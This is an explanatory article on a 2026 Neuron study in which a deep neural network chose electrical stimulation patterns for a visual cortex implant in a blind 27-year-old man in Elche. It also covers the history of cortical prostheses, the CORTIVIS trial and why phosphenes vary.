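# The AI-guided visual cortex implant tested in a blind man (Neuron, 2026)

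## What the study did, and how a visual cortex implant works

A visual cortical prosthesis is a device meant to give a blind person some sight by sending electric current into the visual cortex, the area at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. In 2024, in Elche, Spain, researchers from UC Santa Barbara, ETH Zurich and Miguel Hernández University tested a new way of controlling one. The participant was a 27-year-old man who had lost his sight after a traumatic brain injury and had 96 electrodes temporarily implanted in his visual cortex. The researchers trained a deep neural network, a type of program that learns from examples, to predict how his cortex would respond to different patterns of current. They then used it to find patterns that should produce the responses they had chosen. These patterns came closer to the chosen responses than conventional methods did, and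 needed less current. What the man reported seeing also became more consistent, and his recorded brain activity was a better guide to it than the current settings were. He saw phosphenes, which are spots or shapes of light sometimes compared to stars or fireworks, but did not regain ordinary sight.

*Deep learning-based control of electrically evoked activity in human visual cortex* has three co-first authors: Pehuén Moure of ETH Zurich, Jacob Granley of UC Santa Barbara and Fabrizio Grani of Miguel Hernández University. Shih-Chii Liu, Michael Beyeler and Eduardo Fernández supervised the work at the same three institutions. UC Santa Barbara's *AI Brings Bionic Eye Research into Focus* (2026) describes the study as a proof of concept within a broader feasibility trial in Spain.

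The team posted a preprint under the same title in September 2025, and the journal *Neuron* published the final version online on 7 August 2026. Spanish coverage followed, with Nova Ciencia's *La inteligencia artificial es capaz de adaptar una prótesis visual* (2026) on 27 October and Parolari's (2026) *Un joven de 27 años perdió la vista y recibió un implante* in Gizmodo en Español on 12 November. Parolari describes the same man and the same 2024 sessions, though a reader could easily mistake the story for a new experiment.

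### From the eye to the cortex

In a sighted person, photosensitive cells in the retina, at the back of the eye, turn light into neural signals. After some processing in the retina, the signals leave the eye along the fibres of the retinal ganglion cells, which form the optic nerve. They reach a relay deep in the brain, the lateral geniculate nucleus, and another bundle of fibres carries them to V1, the first stage of the visual cortex. Many later areas then process them in parallel. *The impact of synchronous versus asynchronous electrical stimulation in artificial vision* describes this route and explains that prostheses are possible because many diseases that make the eye insensitive to light leave much of the rest of the pathway intact.

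Which part of the visual pathway a device should stimulate depends on where the damage is. A retinal implant stimulates what remains of the retina, so it needs surviving ganglion cells and a working optic nerve. A cortical implant needs neither, because it stimulates the visual cortex directly. According to the review *Advances in neuroprostheses*, cortical devices may therefore suit most forms of acquired blindness, except blindness caused by injury to the cortex itself.

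That exception did not rule out the study's participant, who went blind through a brain injury, because his visual cortex could still respond to current. UC Santa Barbara says the approach might one day address blindness caused by stroke, neurodegenerative disease or brain injury, among other causes, if the visual cortex can still respond in this way. The word "acquired" also matters, because in people whose visual system never developed, the regions that would have served sight take on other work, such as language or spatial awareness through hearing and touch. Neuroscience News' *AI-Driven Brain Implant Brings “Two-Way” Artificial Vision Closer to Reality*, an article on earlier work by the Elche group, quotes the view that for now an implant has nothing to communicate with in those regions.

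### The map on V1, and what a pulse of current does

V1 contains a map of the visual field, which is everything a person can see while the eyes stay still. Neighbouring points in the field correspond to neighbouring patches of cortex, with the left half of the field on the right side of the brain and the right half on the left. The neurologist Gordon Holmes and others worked out the classical version of this map by comparing where wounded soldiers had damage to the cortex with where in the visual field they could no longer see.

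Electrical stimulation uses the same map in reverse. A neuron communicates by firing action potentials, brief electrical impulses that travel along its fibre to other cells. It fires when the voltage across its membrane shifts far enough, and current from a nearby electrode can cause that shift. Cicmil and Krug (2015), in *Playing the electric light orchestra*, a review of such experiments, describe the effect as reversible and confined to the area around the electrode, though the size of that area depends on the kind of electrode and the strength of the current. Experimenters generally deliver tens or hundreds of pulses a second, each lasting a fraction of a millisecond. In most of the human studies the review lists, the pulses are biphasic, meaning the current flows one way and then back, which limits the build-up of charge in the tissue.

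The later visual areas receive these impulses much as they would receive impulses from the eye, so the person sees light where there is none. This perceived light is called a phosphene, and the lowest current at which someone reports one is the threshold. Winawer and Parvizi (2016) tested how well the position of a phosphene matches the map. They recorded from sites in human visual cortex to find which part of the visual field each site represented, then stimulated the same sites and asked where the light appeared. The two locations matched. They also found that a larger electrical charge affected a larger area of cortex.

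The idea of a cortical prosthesis depends on this correspondence, because it means a designer might be able to place a spot of light by choosing an electrode, and form a shape by choosing several. Most of the field's history concerns how well this works.

### From the surface of the brain to its interior

The German neurosurgeon Otfrid Foerster reported the founding observation for visual cortex implants in 1929. *Development of visual Neuroprostheses* recounts that a patient under local anaesthesia saw points of light when Foerster stimulated the exposed occipital pole, the rearmost tip of the brain.

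Nearly forty years later, Brindley and Lewin (1968) described the first serious attempt at a device in *The sensations produced by electrical stimulation of the visual cortex*. They implanted an array of radio receivers in a blind 52-year-old patient, wired it to electrodes on the surface of the right occipital pole, and triggered it with radio signals from outside the body. The phosphenes appeared in the left half of the visual field, as the map requires. A single electrode commonly produced one very small spot of white light at a constant position, but some produced several spots or a small cloud. With weak stimuli, the phosphenes roughly followed the classical map, while stronger stimuli added extra phosphenes, approximately mirrored about the horizontal midline of the field. When the patient chose to look elsewhere, the phosphenes moved too, which makes sense if V1 maps positions relative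 to the direction of gaze. Stimulating several electrodes at once produced simple, predictable patterns, and Brindley and Lewin concluded that an improved version of their prototype could become a useful prosthesis.

In *Phosphenes produced by electrical stimulation of human occipital cortex*, Dobelle and Mladejovsky (1974) tested conscious volunteers who were already having surgery on the occipital lobe. One electrode usually produced one phosphene, which ranged in size from a starlike point to a large coin at arm's length. A stronger pulse made it brighter. But the phosphenes' positions matched the classical maps only roughly, and under continuous stimulation the light faded after 10 to 15 seconds. Volunteers recognised patterns of up to four phosphenes, though Dobelle and Mladejovsky also noted "a variety of complex interactions" when several electrodes were active together.

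William Dobelle later tried using phosphenes for reading. He and his colleagues picked six electrodes whose phosphenes formed the three-by-two grid of a Braille cell and showed a blind volunteer single letters for half a second each. The volunteer named 73 to 85 per cent of them correctly. *Reading Visual Braille with a Retinal Prosthesis*, which reports these figures for comparison with its own, notes that the six phosphenes were not arranged like the electrodes. This is probably because an array several centimetres across covers multiple folds of the cortex, so two electrodes side by side on the surface may sit over distant parts of the visual map. Dobelle could get round this by mapping where each phosphene appeared and choosing electrodes accordingly, but the mapping is slow and takes longer with every electrode added.

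Surface electrodes also had a more basic limit. Because they lie outside the tissue they are meant to excite, they need currents on the order of milliamps (thousandths of an ampere). *Multichannel stimulation module as a tool for animal studies* explains that the contacts must then be millimetres wide, because smaller ones would risk splitting the water in the surrounding fluid. *Toward Long-Term Communication With the Brain in the Blind by Intracortical Stimulation* estimates that a wide contact carrying a strong current excites about a cubic centimetre of brain at once. The same review links these large contacts and strong currents to the early devices' coarse resolution, to epileptic seizures, and to pain from stimulation of the scalp and the membranes around the brain.

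Putting the electrodes inside the cortex reduced the current needed and improved resolution. In *Feasibility of a visual prosthesis for the blind* (1996), Schmidt, Bak and colleagues reported implanting 38 penetrating microelectrodes for four months in a 42-year-old woman who had been totally blind for 22 years. She saw phosphenes from 34 of them. Most thresholds were below 25 microamps (millionths of an ampere), and the lowest was 1.9. Across the literature, Cicmil and Krug estimate that penetrating electrodes need a tenth to a hundredth of the current that surface electrodes do. Electrodes half a millimetre apart produced separate phosphenes, a spacing about five times closer than was typically possible with surface stimulation, but at a quarter of a millimetre the phosphenes usually merged.

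The phosphenes produced by needle electrodes still differed from the dots of a display. They dimmed when Schmidt and colleagues repeated the stimulation over several minutes, and most appeared in a small part of the visual field. Producing two at once could change how far away each seemed. In 1996, Schmidt and colleagues were more cautious than Brindley and Lewin had been in 1968. They wanted tests of complex images in blind volunteers before anyone called such a prosthesis feasible.

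The Elche implant belongs to this second line. It is a Utah array, a small grid of about 100 needle electrodes that enter the cortex, and it can record neural activity as well as stimulate it. According to the survey by Cicmil and Krug, Brindley and Lewin, Dobelle and Mladejovsky, and Schmidt and colleagues made no neural recordings in their older experiments. They knew what current they had sent and what the person said, but they had to guess what the cortex had done in between.

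### Open-loop and closed-loop stimulation

An open-loop system delivers stimulation fixed in advance, while a closed-loop system adjusts the stimulation in response to recorded brain activity, much as a thermostat adjusts a heater in response to room temperature. Most visual implants are open-loop, as UC Santa Barbara's *AI Closed the Loop on a Vision Implant* notes. Open-loop devices rely on the same pulse having much the same effect each time, but in the visual cortex the effect often varies.

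The article also contrasts visual prostheses with the brain-computer interfaces that let paralysed people speak or move a cursor. Those interfaces record brain activity and decode what the user intends, whereas a visual prosthesis has to produce activity by stimulating the brain with current. To do that well, its makers need to know how the individual user's brain responds to current. The Utah array helps because it both stimulates and records, so it can measure the response to each pulse.

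In the *Neuron* study, the network learned from evoked responses, the activity recorded after each stimulation. It also received the resting activity recorded immediately before a pulse, so that the choice of pattern could depend on the cortex's state at that moment.

The Elche group had already connected recording with stimulation in an implant described in *Science Advances*, which records the brain's responses and adapts to them in real time, according to Universidad Miguel Hernández's *New Science Advances paper brings us closer to restoring sight*. Grani and Fernández worked on both studies. The newer element is the deep network, which chooses the current for many electrodes together. Researchers usually calibrate electrodes by hand, one at a time. According to the *Neuron* abstract, this does not scale.

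### Control, consistency and prediction

The study supports a more limited claim than the one in Parolari's headline, which is that an AI can better control what the man perceives. The difference is easy to miss because the study reports three findings that sound alike.

The best-documented finding concerns control of neural activity. The researchers set a target response, used the network to find a stimulation pattern for it, delivered that pattern and compared the recorded response with the target. The test was whether the two matched, not what the man experienced, so the finding would hold even if he had seen nothing. Nova Ciencia's headline, about adapting a prosthesis to a blind person's brain response, is closer to describing this result.

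The *Neuron* abstract reports that the man had "more consistent perception" with the network's patterns, and the preprint's abstract reports "more stable percepts". Neither gives a figure, and UC Santa Barbara's account of the results omits the finding. Consistency may matter a good deal to future users, since nobody can learn to read a letter that looks different each time it is shown, but a percept can be stable without being the intended one.

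The man said whether he saw a phosphene and, in some experiments, described its shape, size, brightness and colour. The activity recorded after stimulation predicted his answers better than the stimulation settings did. This finding does not depend on how well the network chose patterns. The university's own news article is a little imprecise on this point. In *Deep learning refines how bionic eyes communicate with the brain*, Herrick (2026) first credits the model with helping to predict what the participant perceived, and only later credits the recordings.

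Controlling what a person sees would require working backward from a desired percept, such as a short vertical line, to the cortical response that goes with it, and then to the current that produces that response. The study demonstrates the last step, finding the current, and its finding on prediction is a reason to think that the right cortical response can also be worked out.

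## The participant, the implant and the trial in Spain

The 27-year-old man in the *Neuron* study received his implant at Hospital IMED Elche in 2024, and the plan was to remove it after six months. The experiments took place in Eduardo Fernández's laboratory at Miguel Hernández University, and according to UC Santa Barbara, members of Michael Beyeler's group travelled from California to conduct them. UC Santa Barbara's accounts omit how long the man had been blind and exactly where in his visual cortex the array lay, details that would help in judging how far his results might apply to other people.

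The Utah array covers very little of the brain. In *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array*, Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues (2021) describe the version they used in an earlier volunteer, which had ten rows of ten needles, each 1.5 millimetres long, over a patch of cortex 3.6 millimetres square. Wires run from the needles to a connector that surgeons screw to the skull. The array works only when researchers plug equipment into this connector to send current and record activity.

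### The CORTIVIS trial

The *Neuron* study is part of a feasibility trial. UC Santa Barbara does not give the trial's registration number, but the hospital, laboratory, supervising scientist and type of implant all match Miguel Hernández University's CORTIVIS trial (NCT02983370). A feasibility trial tests whether a procedure is practical and safe enough to be worth developing, and is not designed to show that a treatment works.

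The ClinicalTrials.Veeva entry for the CORTIVIS trial, *Development of a Cortical Visual Neuroprosthesis for the Blind*, lists a single group of five planned participants. All of them receive the implant, and everyone involved knows it. The entry gives the primary purpose as "other", not treatment. The investigators want to learn how much current produces a phosphene, what people see, and whether volunteers can learn to make sense of it.

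Volunteers must be between 18 and 70, in excellent general health, and severely impaired in both eyes. They must also have had at least 12 years of useful sight, which makes it likely that their visual cortex developed normally. The trial excludes anyone with a history of seizures, as a precaution, because the experiment sends current into the brain. It also excludes people with "any other neurological disorder", yet the same entry lists brain injury among the causes of blindness that a cortical device might one day address. It is unclear how the investigators applied this rule to a man who had lost his sight through a head injury.

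The trial's first volunteer was a 57-year-old woman. Before she joined, the team explained the procedures and risks and told her to expect no benefit in the short or long term. Fernández and colleagues report that she understood the main purpose was to gain knowledge for a future prosthesis. A hospital ethics committee in Elche approved the protocol, and she gave written consent before any procedure began.

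The trial demanded a lot of the participant, who did not stand to benefit from it. She had one operation to implant the array and another to remove it. In between, she attended sessions five days a week, once or twice a day, for up to four hours at a time, and received a total of about 540 hours of stimulation. After three months, the screws holding the connector to her skull came loose, and the team had to reattach it under local anaesthetic.

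The registry entry is much more optimistic than the consent procedure, with expectations of "truly meaningful visual percepts" and a substantial improvement in blind people's standard of living. The two are compatible if the registry entry refers to a future device and the consent warning to the present volunteer, but a blind person reading both could easily confuse them. Fernández said in an interview for Ara's *Electrodes in the brain* that the aim was functional vision for simple tasks, such as finding one's way or reading large print, and warned against creating false expectations.

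### Choosing the site and placing the array

The surgeon has to implant the array in cortex that still produces phosphenes, is within reach, and has no large blood vessel running across it. The team can test for phosphenes without surgery by using transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head induces a current in the brain beneath it. The first volunteer reliably saw phosphenes when the coil was over the right side of her visual cortex, especially near the occipital pole, so the team chose that side.

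Magnetic resonance scans then provided a three-dimensional model of her brain's surface and its blood vessels. Researchers can map a sighted person's visual cortex by showing pictures during a scan, but she could not see them. Fernández and colleagues predicted the map from the folds of her cortex, because the boundaries between visual areas tend to follow those folds.

The team chose the border between V1 and V2, the next visual area. Near the occipital pole, this border is easier to reach than much of V1, which lies on the inner face of the brain, inside a deep fold that also contains an important artery. The team had also found that stimulation beyond V1 still produced phosphenes in orderly positions in patients having brain surgery for epilepsy or tumours.

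The surgeons performed a craniotomy on the first volunteer, removing a piece of skull to expose the brain. They opened the membrane underneath and drove the array's needles into the cortex with a pneumatic inserter, a tool powered by compressed air. A scan after the operation confirmed the array's position. Six months later, the surgeons opened the skull again and removed the array, which had very little scar tissue around it. Fernández and colleagues report no complications from either operation.

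The surgery has changed since then. Pablo González-López, the neurosurgeon who developed the procedure, described its history in an abstract for the October 2026 congress The Brain and The Chip (2026). His team first used anatomical landmarks to locate the site. They then adopted neuronavigation, which shows a surgeon where an instrument is on the patient's scans, and later added a robot to control the path to the target. *Robot-assisted implantation of a microelectrode array in the occipital lobe* (Rocca, Lehner and colleagues, 2023) is a technical note on the robotic method, under the same trial number.

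Surgeons still have to open the skull, though the robot may allow a smaller opening. The review *Brain–Computer Interfaces* reports that the method had a placement error of less than a millimetre in three blind volunteers, which is accurate enough to reach a chosen patch of cortex and avoid a blood vessel. But an error close to a full millimetre would be more than twice the distance between neighbouring needles, so researchers cannot reliably predict from the surgical plan where each electrode's phosphene will appear and have to ask the volunteer.

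González-López says the newer approach seems to have improved precision, recovery and the early performance of the electrodes, but that the sample is too small for a firm comparison. The team also gained experience with every operation, so later volunteers might have fared better even without the robot. UC Santa Barbara does not say which technique the surgeons used on the 27-year-old.

### Five volunteers

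González-López dates the first human implantation to 2018 and counts five volunteers by October 2026. DataLookout's *Development of a Cortical Visual Neuroprosthesis for the Blind*, which tracks the registry record, lists a later start for the trial, October 2019. The planned enrolment is also five, although the trial was still recruiting when the university updated the record in May 2026. The record estimates completion in October 2028.

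The 2025 *Science Advances* study, on an implant that adapts to the brain's responses, involved two of these people. A researcher on the earlier work described them as "two new participants" in a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, so the first volunteer was not one of them. The sources don't show whether the 27-year-old took part. Fernández told Ara in 2025 that the team had implanted four people. Excluding the first volunteer leaves three candidates for the two places, probably including the 27-year-old, who received his array in 2024.

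Fernández also said that all four had damage to the optic nerve, which connects the eye to the brain. If his count included the 27-year-old, the man's head injury had damaged this nerve, though UC Santa Barbara's accounts do not specify this.

### The volunteer who regained some natural sight

*The unexpected sight* (Alfaro, Soo and colleagues, 2026) describes another volunteer, a 65-year-old man who unexpectedly began to see again with his own eyes soon after he received the implant. His case matters for anyone considering the trial because he is the only participant known to have gained lasting sight, and because the cause is hard to determine.

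The participant had lost his sight to non-arteritic anterior ischaemic optic neuropathy (NAION), in which the front of the optic nerve loses its blood supply. It affected his right eye at the end of 2018 and his left eye six weeks later. By the time he enrolled, he could not perceive light, and his optic nerves looked pale, a sign that they had wasted away. His right pupil did not react to light, and the reaction in his left was barely visible.

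Before the operation, the team gave the man the Basic Assessment of Light and Motion, a computer test for people with almost no vision. It checks whether they can detect light, locate it, separate flashes in time and follow movement. He could not see the screen and scored below chance. His visual evoked potentials were also nearly undetectable. These are small electrical signals recorded at the back of the scalp while someone watches a checkerboard whose black and white squares keep swapping.

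The surgeons implanted the array three years and ten months after he went blind. Two days later, while he was still in hospital, the researchers began sending short bursts of current through individual electrodes to find his thresholds. During these tests he suddenly said that he could see lights and movement in front of him. Volunteers often see more spontaneous phosphenes in the first weeks after such an implant, so the researchers explained this and tried to reassure him. He insisted that he could see people moving near him. His wife, who was in the room, confirmed that he had not reported seeing anything since he went blind. A researcher then held out their arms in different positions, and he described each one correctly. He said that he saw something like a shadow.

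Formal testing supported his account. A week after surgery he got the top score for detecting light, and within a month he got the top score on every part of the test, using either eye alone or both together. The researchers switched the array off for these assessments, so he was not reporting phosphenes from the implant.

He could now also take the Freiburg test, which measures visual acuity, the finest detail a person can make out. His acuity rose month by month, and Alfaro and colleagues put the gain after six months at 23 times the baseline with both eyes open, 19 times with the left eye alone and 15 times with the right. These multiples are less precise than they sound. He had not attempted the test before surgery because he could not see the screen, so the baseline cannot be his score on it. He also started from almost no sight, and at its best his vision remained within the World Health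 Organization's range for blindness, at about the level of counting fingers held up in front of him.

Even so, it let him identify shapes and letters, read large characters and reach for objects more smoothly, and he felt more confident moving around. The team removed the array after six months. His acuity held fairly steady for the next two months and then declined, particularly in the right eye. Eighteen months after removal, his acuity with both eyes was still 11 times the baseline.

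The evoked potentials give much better objective evidence of recovery for his left eye than for his right. At two and five months, the signal from his left eye was stronger than before surgery, though it arrived later than in five sighted people tested for comparison. The signal from his right eye stayed weak throughout, even as his measured acuity in that eye rose 15-fold.

### Why the cause remains uncertain

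The timing suggests that the stimulation may have restored his sight, and the most obvious alternative, that he would have recovered anyway, seems unlikely. Alfaro and colleagues cite reports that up to 42.7 per cent of people with NAION regain at least three lines on an eye chart, but this usually happens within weeks and rarely after two or three months. He had been blind for more than three years.

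But the operation could explain the timing almost as well as the electrical stimulation could. The surgeons had inserted 100 needles into his cortex only two days before the first stimulation, and the paper describes no test of his sight in between. Inserting needles can also affect how brain tissue behaves, as the increase in spontaneous phosphenes after implantation suggests. Researchers can't tell the two possible causes apart from one man's case. They would need comparable patients who received an array but no current, and CORTIVIS has no such group.

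The team also set aside at least half an hour a day for him to practise searching for objects, following them or telling letters apart. Alfaro and colleagues think this training, together with his motivation, played a significant role. It can hardly explain the first shadows he saw in hospital, but it might explain much of the improvement over the following months. Some of the gain in his scores could reflect better use of the same faint signal. His later decline doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training, because the intensive programme of experiments ended when the array was removed.

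Of the four participants tested by the time of the paper, he was the only one whose natural sight measurably and lastingly improved. He was also the only one whose pupil still reacted to light, which means that some signal from his left eye was reaching his brain before the surgery. In the evoked potentials recorded before surgery, the response from that eye was also slightly above the background noise. His sight may have improved because he had a surviving connection, too weak for him to notice, that the surgery, the current or the practice made usable. If so, volunteers without such a connection have little reason to hope for the same result.

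Alfaro and colleagues suggest that stimulation may have prompted the release of substances that keep neurons healthy and help them form new connections, or that it may have reduced inhibition in the cortex and so let existing connections carry more signals. The second explanation seems to fit better with a change that appeared within two days, since new connections take time to grow. The team measured neither process.

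If local stimulation brought back the sight, it should have returned mainly in the part of the visual field served by the array's patch of cortex. Alfaro and colleagues propose testing this by measuring evoked potentials from separate quarters or halves of the field. They also note that people with very low vision often cannot hold their gaze still, which makes it hard to know which part of the field a test image has reached.

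## Why the same stimulation can produce different percepts

Two electrodes carrying the same current can produce quite different phosphenes, or together produce only one. A single electrode may produce a phosphene after one train of pulses and nothing after the next. Fine and Boynton (2024), in *A virtual patient simulation modeling the neural and perceptual effects*, call it misleading to think of an implant as a football scoreboard, where each electrode lights one dot in a fixed place and a designer makes a letter by switching on the right ones. Researchers can measure lasting differences between electrodes and adjust for them, but settings fixed in advance cannot adjust for changes from one moment to the next.

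Much of the human evidence on penetrating electrodes comes from the first CORTIVIS volunteer, the 57-year-old woman who had a Utah array for six months. She had been unable to perceive light for 16 years. Fernández and colleagues usually sent a train of 50 biphasic pulses over a sixth of a second, marked by a tone, and asked her what she saw. On some trials they played the tone but sent no current.

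These sham trials mattered because she also saw phosphenes without stimulation. In the first days after surgery, one appeared every five to ten seconds, and she needed about two months of almost daily sessions to learn to tell them apart from the evoked ones. She then reported a phosphene on 947 of 1,000 trials with current above threshold, and on only 23 of 500 sham trials. Unreliable reporting therefore probably does not explain most of the variation in whether she saw something, though her reports of where she saw it are harder to check.

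### Differences between electrodes

The woman saw phosphenes from 88 of the 96 electrodes. The mean threshold for a single electrode was 66.8 microamps (standard deviation 36.5). Thresholds ranged from 7 to 128 microamps, the highest current the team tried, so a current that produces a phosphene on one electrode may produce nothing on another.

The position of each needle's tip probably explains part of the difference. The review *Intracortical Microstimulation in Brain–Computer Interfaces* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the same pulse settings can activate different neurons depending on the site, the layer of cortex and the state of the tissue. The needles in the Elche array were all the same length, but the cortex is curved, so their tips may well have reached different layers.

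The phosphenes also differed in size across electrodes. Most looked like pinpoints of light, but the woman's size ratings ranged from 0.5 to 3.5 on a scale from 0 to 5. Raising the current through an electrode made its phosphene brighter but not significantly larger.

All the phosphenes appeared near the centre of her visual field, on the left, as the position of the array on the map predicted. Within that small region, however, electrodes along one column of the array did not produce an orderly line of phosphenes. Beauchamp, Bosking and colleagues, in *Raising the stakes for cortical visual prostheses* (2021), a commentary on the experiment, suggest several possible reasons, including current that activates distant neurons and a map that is more disordered in blind people. But they advise against accepting the second explanation until researchers have ruled out simpler errors, such as those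 caused by eye movements. Phosphenes move with the eyes, and a blind person has no visible target to look at. Fernández and colleagues asked the woman to touch a small post at the centre of a tablet and look straight ahead, and the positions she then reported for an electrode's phosphene varied by less than half a degree between sessions.

A scrambled but stable map would be a manageable problem, because designers could work round it as Dobelle did for Braille.

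### How far the current reaches

In the simplest model of stimulation, a pulse excites the neurons within a sphere around the electrode's tip, and the current needed grows with the square of the distance:

*I* = *kr*²

Here *I* is the current, *r* is the distance from the tip and *k* is a constant. *Somatosensory cortex microstimulation modulates primary motor and premotor cortex neurons* cites an early estimate, from animal experiments, that one 40-microamp pulse directly excites cell bodies up to 0.4 millimetres away, which makes *k* 250 microamps per square millimetre. At the Elche volunteer's mean threshold of 66.8 microamps, the radius would be just over half a millimetre. The needles of a Utah array are only 0.4 millimetres apart, so on this estimate a typical electrode at threshold also excites neurons around its neighbours.

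The sphere is only a rough guide, because current also excites axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's impulses to other cells. Some of these fibres only pass by the electrode. An impulse that starts in one can travel back to a distant cell body as well as forward to the cells the fibre contacts. According to Hu and colleagues, imaging and modelling studies suggest that stimulation activates a sparse, scattered set of neurons rather than every neuron within the sphere. Rapid trains of pulses extend the effect, because the inputs from successive pulses add up in the receiving neurons.

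Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin (2018), in *Spatio-temporal characteristics of population responses evoked by microstimulation in the barrel cortex*, used a voltage-sensitive dye to measure how far the evoked activity spread in anaesthetised rats. A single pulse or a short train evoked activity across a few millimetres of cortex, roughly the width of a Utah array. The dye also reacts to voltage changes too small to make a neuron fire, so the area where neurons fired was probably smaller.

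Human evidence is more indirect. Strong surface currents produced mirrored phosphenes in Brindley and Lewin's patient, and Cicmil and Krug mention that the current may have spread from the upper part of V1 to the lower part, which represents the other half of the visual field. Huang, Kay and colleagues (2026) report in *Single pulse electrical stimulation in white matter modulates iEEG visual responses* that pulses to white matter, which consists largely of axons, altered visual responses in people's early visual cortex. Neither finding shows how far the effects of a penetrating electrode reach, but both fit the idea that current can have effects well beyond its target.

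### Electrodes used together

If nearby electrodes excite overlapping groups of neurons, their phosphenes should not simply add up, and in the Elche volunteer they usually did not. Fernández and colleagues stimulated 50 pairs of electrodes ten times each. She saw two phosphenes on only 23.6 per cent of trials and a single, larger one on the rest. When the two pulse trains were more than a quarter of a second apart, even electrodes separated by 0.4 millimetres produced two distinct phosphenes 90 per cent of the time. However, two flashes must also be easier to count when one follows the other.

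Stimulating four neighbouring electrodes together also lowered the mean threshold by 28 per cent, to 48.0 microamps per electrode. The total current entering the cortex was therefore nearly three times what a single electrode needed. *The impact of synchronous versus asynchronous electrical stimulation in artificial vision* explains that slightly shifting the timing of pulses between electrodes can also alter the percept, even when each electrode's own settings stay the same.

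In the last month of the experiment, the team tried to produce letters with up to 16 electrodes, the most their stimulator could drive at once. The woman recognised some, including i, L, C, V and O. When she was given two letters to choose from, she was right more than 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Choosing between two letters is easier than reading, because any consistent difference between the two percepts would be enough to choose correctly. With practice she learned to tell a large O from a small one without error, so at least some patterns were consistent enough to learn.

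But the team could not produce the whole alphabet, and she did not recognise many of the patterns as letters. Stimulating a group of four electrodes and a separate group of three unexpectedly produced a pattern that looked like an L. Beauchamp and colleagues argue in their commentary that eye movements and imprecise reporting cannot easily explain such results. This seems right, since a shift in gaze should move the whole pattern without changing its shape.

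### Tracing a letter

Beauchamp, Oswalt and colleagues (2020) had earlier suggested a way round the problem in *Dynamic Stimulation of Visual Cortex Produces Form Vision*. They used surface electrodes in two blind people and in sighted patients who already had electrodes in place for epilepsy evaluation. When they stimulated five electrodes at once in one participant, they expected five phosphenes, but the participant saw only two large ones. A different set of five gave the same result. No participant recognised a letter when the electrodes were active together.

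Beauchamp and colleagues then traced the letters. They first mapped where each electrode's phosphene appeared, then stimulated the electrodes one after another in the order of the pen stroke. They compare this to touch. Several blunt probes pressed into the palm in the shape of a Z feel like a blob, but a single probe drawn along the same path is easy to recognise.

Current steering could also fill the gaps, by dividing the current between two neighbouring electrodes to produce a phosphene between the places where each electrode alone would produce one. The researchers tested five divisions of current in one of the blind participants. The phosphenes appeared at five separate places along a horizontal line, and moved steadily from one end to the other as the balance changed.

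With tracing, one blind participant correctly named 14 of 15 sequences from a set of five patterns, and the other named 37 of 40 from a set of four. The second participant could also tell upward lines from downward ones at 86 lines a minute, with 87 per cent accuracy.

The evidence that tracing works is stronger than the evidence for how much better it is than simultaneous stimulation. Beauchamp and colleagues acknowledge that their two blind participants had only five and six electrodes in use, too few to display a set of letters all at once even if every phosphene had stayed separate. They also used currents of several milliamps in these participants, and note that penetrating electrodes, which excite less tissue, may interact differently. Simultaneous stimulation can sometimes work with penetrating electrodes, since the Elche volunteer saw letters this way. Tracing also takes time, so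 the object may move or change before the shape is finished.

### The state of the cortex before a pulse

Percepts depend on where the electrodes are and how researchers combine them, but repeating exactly the same stimulation can also change what a person sees. In one test, Fernández and colleagues sent the same 78-microamp pulse train through one electrode ten times, two seconds apart. Nearby neurons increased their firing, but the woman saw a phosphene only on the last four trials.

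Six misses followed by four phosphenes look more like a gradual change than like chance from trial to trial. Four successes placed at random among ten trials would all come at the end in only one of 210 possible orders. But the researchers chose this run as an illustration, so it may be tidier than most. The change could have come from the earlier stimulation trains, a drift in the brain's own activity or her attention.

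Neurons usually fired more after stimulation, but on about 15 per cent of trials Fernández and colleagues recorded a drop in firing at some electrodes. Sometimes firing fell at every electrode they had stimulated, and she still reported a weak percept.

Ongoing activity probably accounts for some of this variation. Neurons are active even when nothing is stimulating them, and a neuron that is already close to firing needs less stimulation. The human evidence comes mostly from natural stimuli and movements. *The role of prestimulus activity in visual extinction* cites findings that fluctuations in visual areas affect whether a person detects an image that appears a moment later, and an experiment in which ongoing brain activity accounted for 74 per cent of the spontaneous variation in how hard people pressed a button. Neither finding involved an implant, so the 74 per cent figure can't be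 used to predict how much phosphenes should vary. The network in the *Neuron* study receives resting activity as an input because of this kind of variation.

### Adaptation and changes in the tissue

Neurons can also respond less after repeated stimulation. Phosphenes faded or dimmed in this way in the older human experiments. But Fernández and colleagues found no significant change in brightness or size when they sent 30 trains at twice the threshold through each of five electrodes in the Elche volunteer. The four-second gaps between trains may have given the neurons time to recover, and an implant connected to a camera would probably have to stimulate much more often.

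Experiments in animals show how pulse rate affects this. *Activation and depression of neural and hemodynamic responses* describes imaging of the mouse visual cortex, in which a period of reduced activity followed the initial response and lower pulse rates produced stronger activation. In rats, Nivinsky Margalit and Slovin found that high-frequency trains produced a weaker sustained response than slower trains of the same length. The Elche volunteer, however, needed relatively little charge per pulse to detect brief trains at a high rate of 300 pulses a second. The best rate for making a phosphene appear may therefore differ from the best rate for keeping it visible, though the comparison is across species and brain areas.

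Other changes take months. Silicon electrodes are millions of times stiffer than brain tissue, so small movements of the brain can injure the tissue around them. Hu and colleagues describe how the injury leads to inflammation and then to a scar that separates the electrode from the neurons. They add that strong or prolonged stimulation can also contribute to drifting thresholds and loss of neurons.

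Over the last four months of the Elche experiment, the mean single-electrode threshold rose from 64.8 to 80.4 microamps, an increase of 24 per cent. Fernández and colleagues report 19.4 per cent, which is the rise as a share of the final value. Scarring is not an obvious explanation, since the surgeons found very little when they removed the array. The electrodes' impedance, a measure of how strongly they and the surrounding tissue oppose the current, had also returned to about its original level after an early rise. The thresholds for groups of four electrodes stayed very stable, which suggests that groups may be less sensitive to whatever had changed.

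### A limit in the cortex itself

Fine and Boynton argue that, for the foreseeable future, the organisation of the visual cortex will limit what people see more than the engineering will, even though smaller and more numerous electrodes might seem to solve many of these problems.

The argument relies on a "virtual patient", a computer model that produces an image of the likely phosphene from an electrode's position and pulse settings. One part of the model calculates brightness over time. It treats the stimulated neurons as leaky stores that accumulate current and quickly lose it, and it reduces the response to pulses that arrive close together. The calculated brightness then levels off as the stimulation gets stronger.

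The other part of the model calculates the phosphene's shape from receptive fields. A neuron's receptive field is the region of the visual field where light affects its firing. The model gives every point on a simulated V1 a receptive field, weights each field by the strength of the current at that point, and adds them together. The resulting phosphene may therefore not resemble the shape of the electrode or the patch of tissue the electrode excites.

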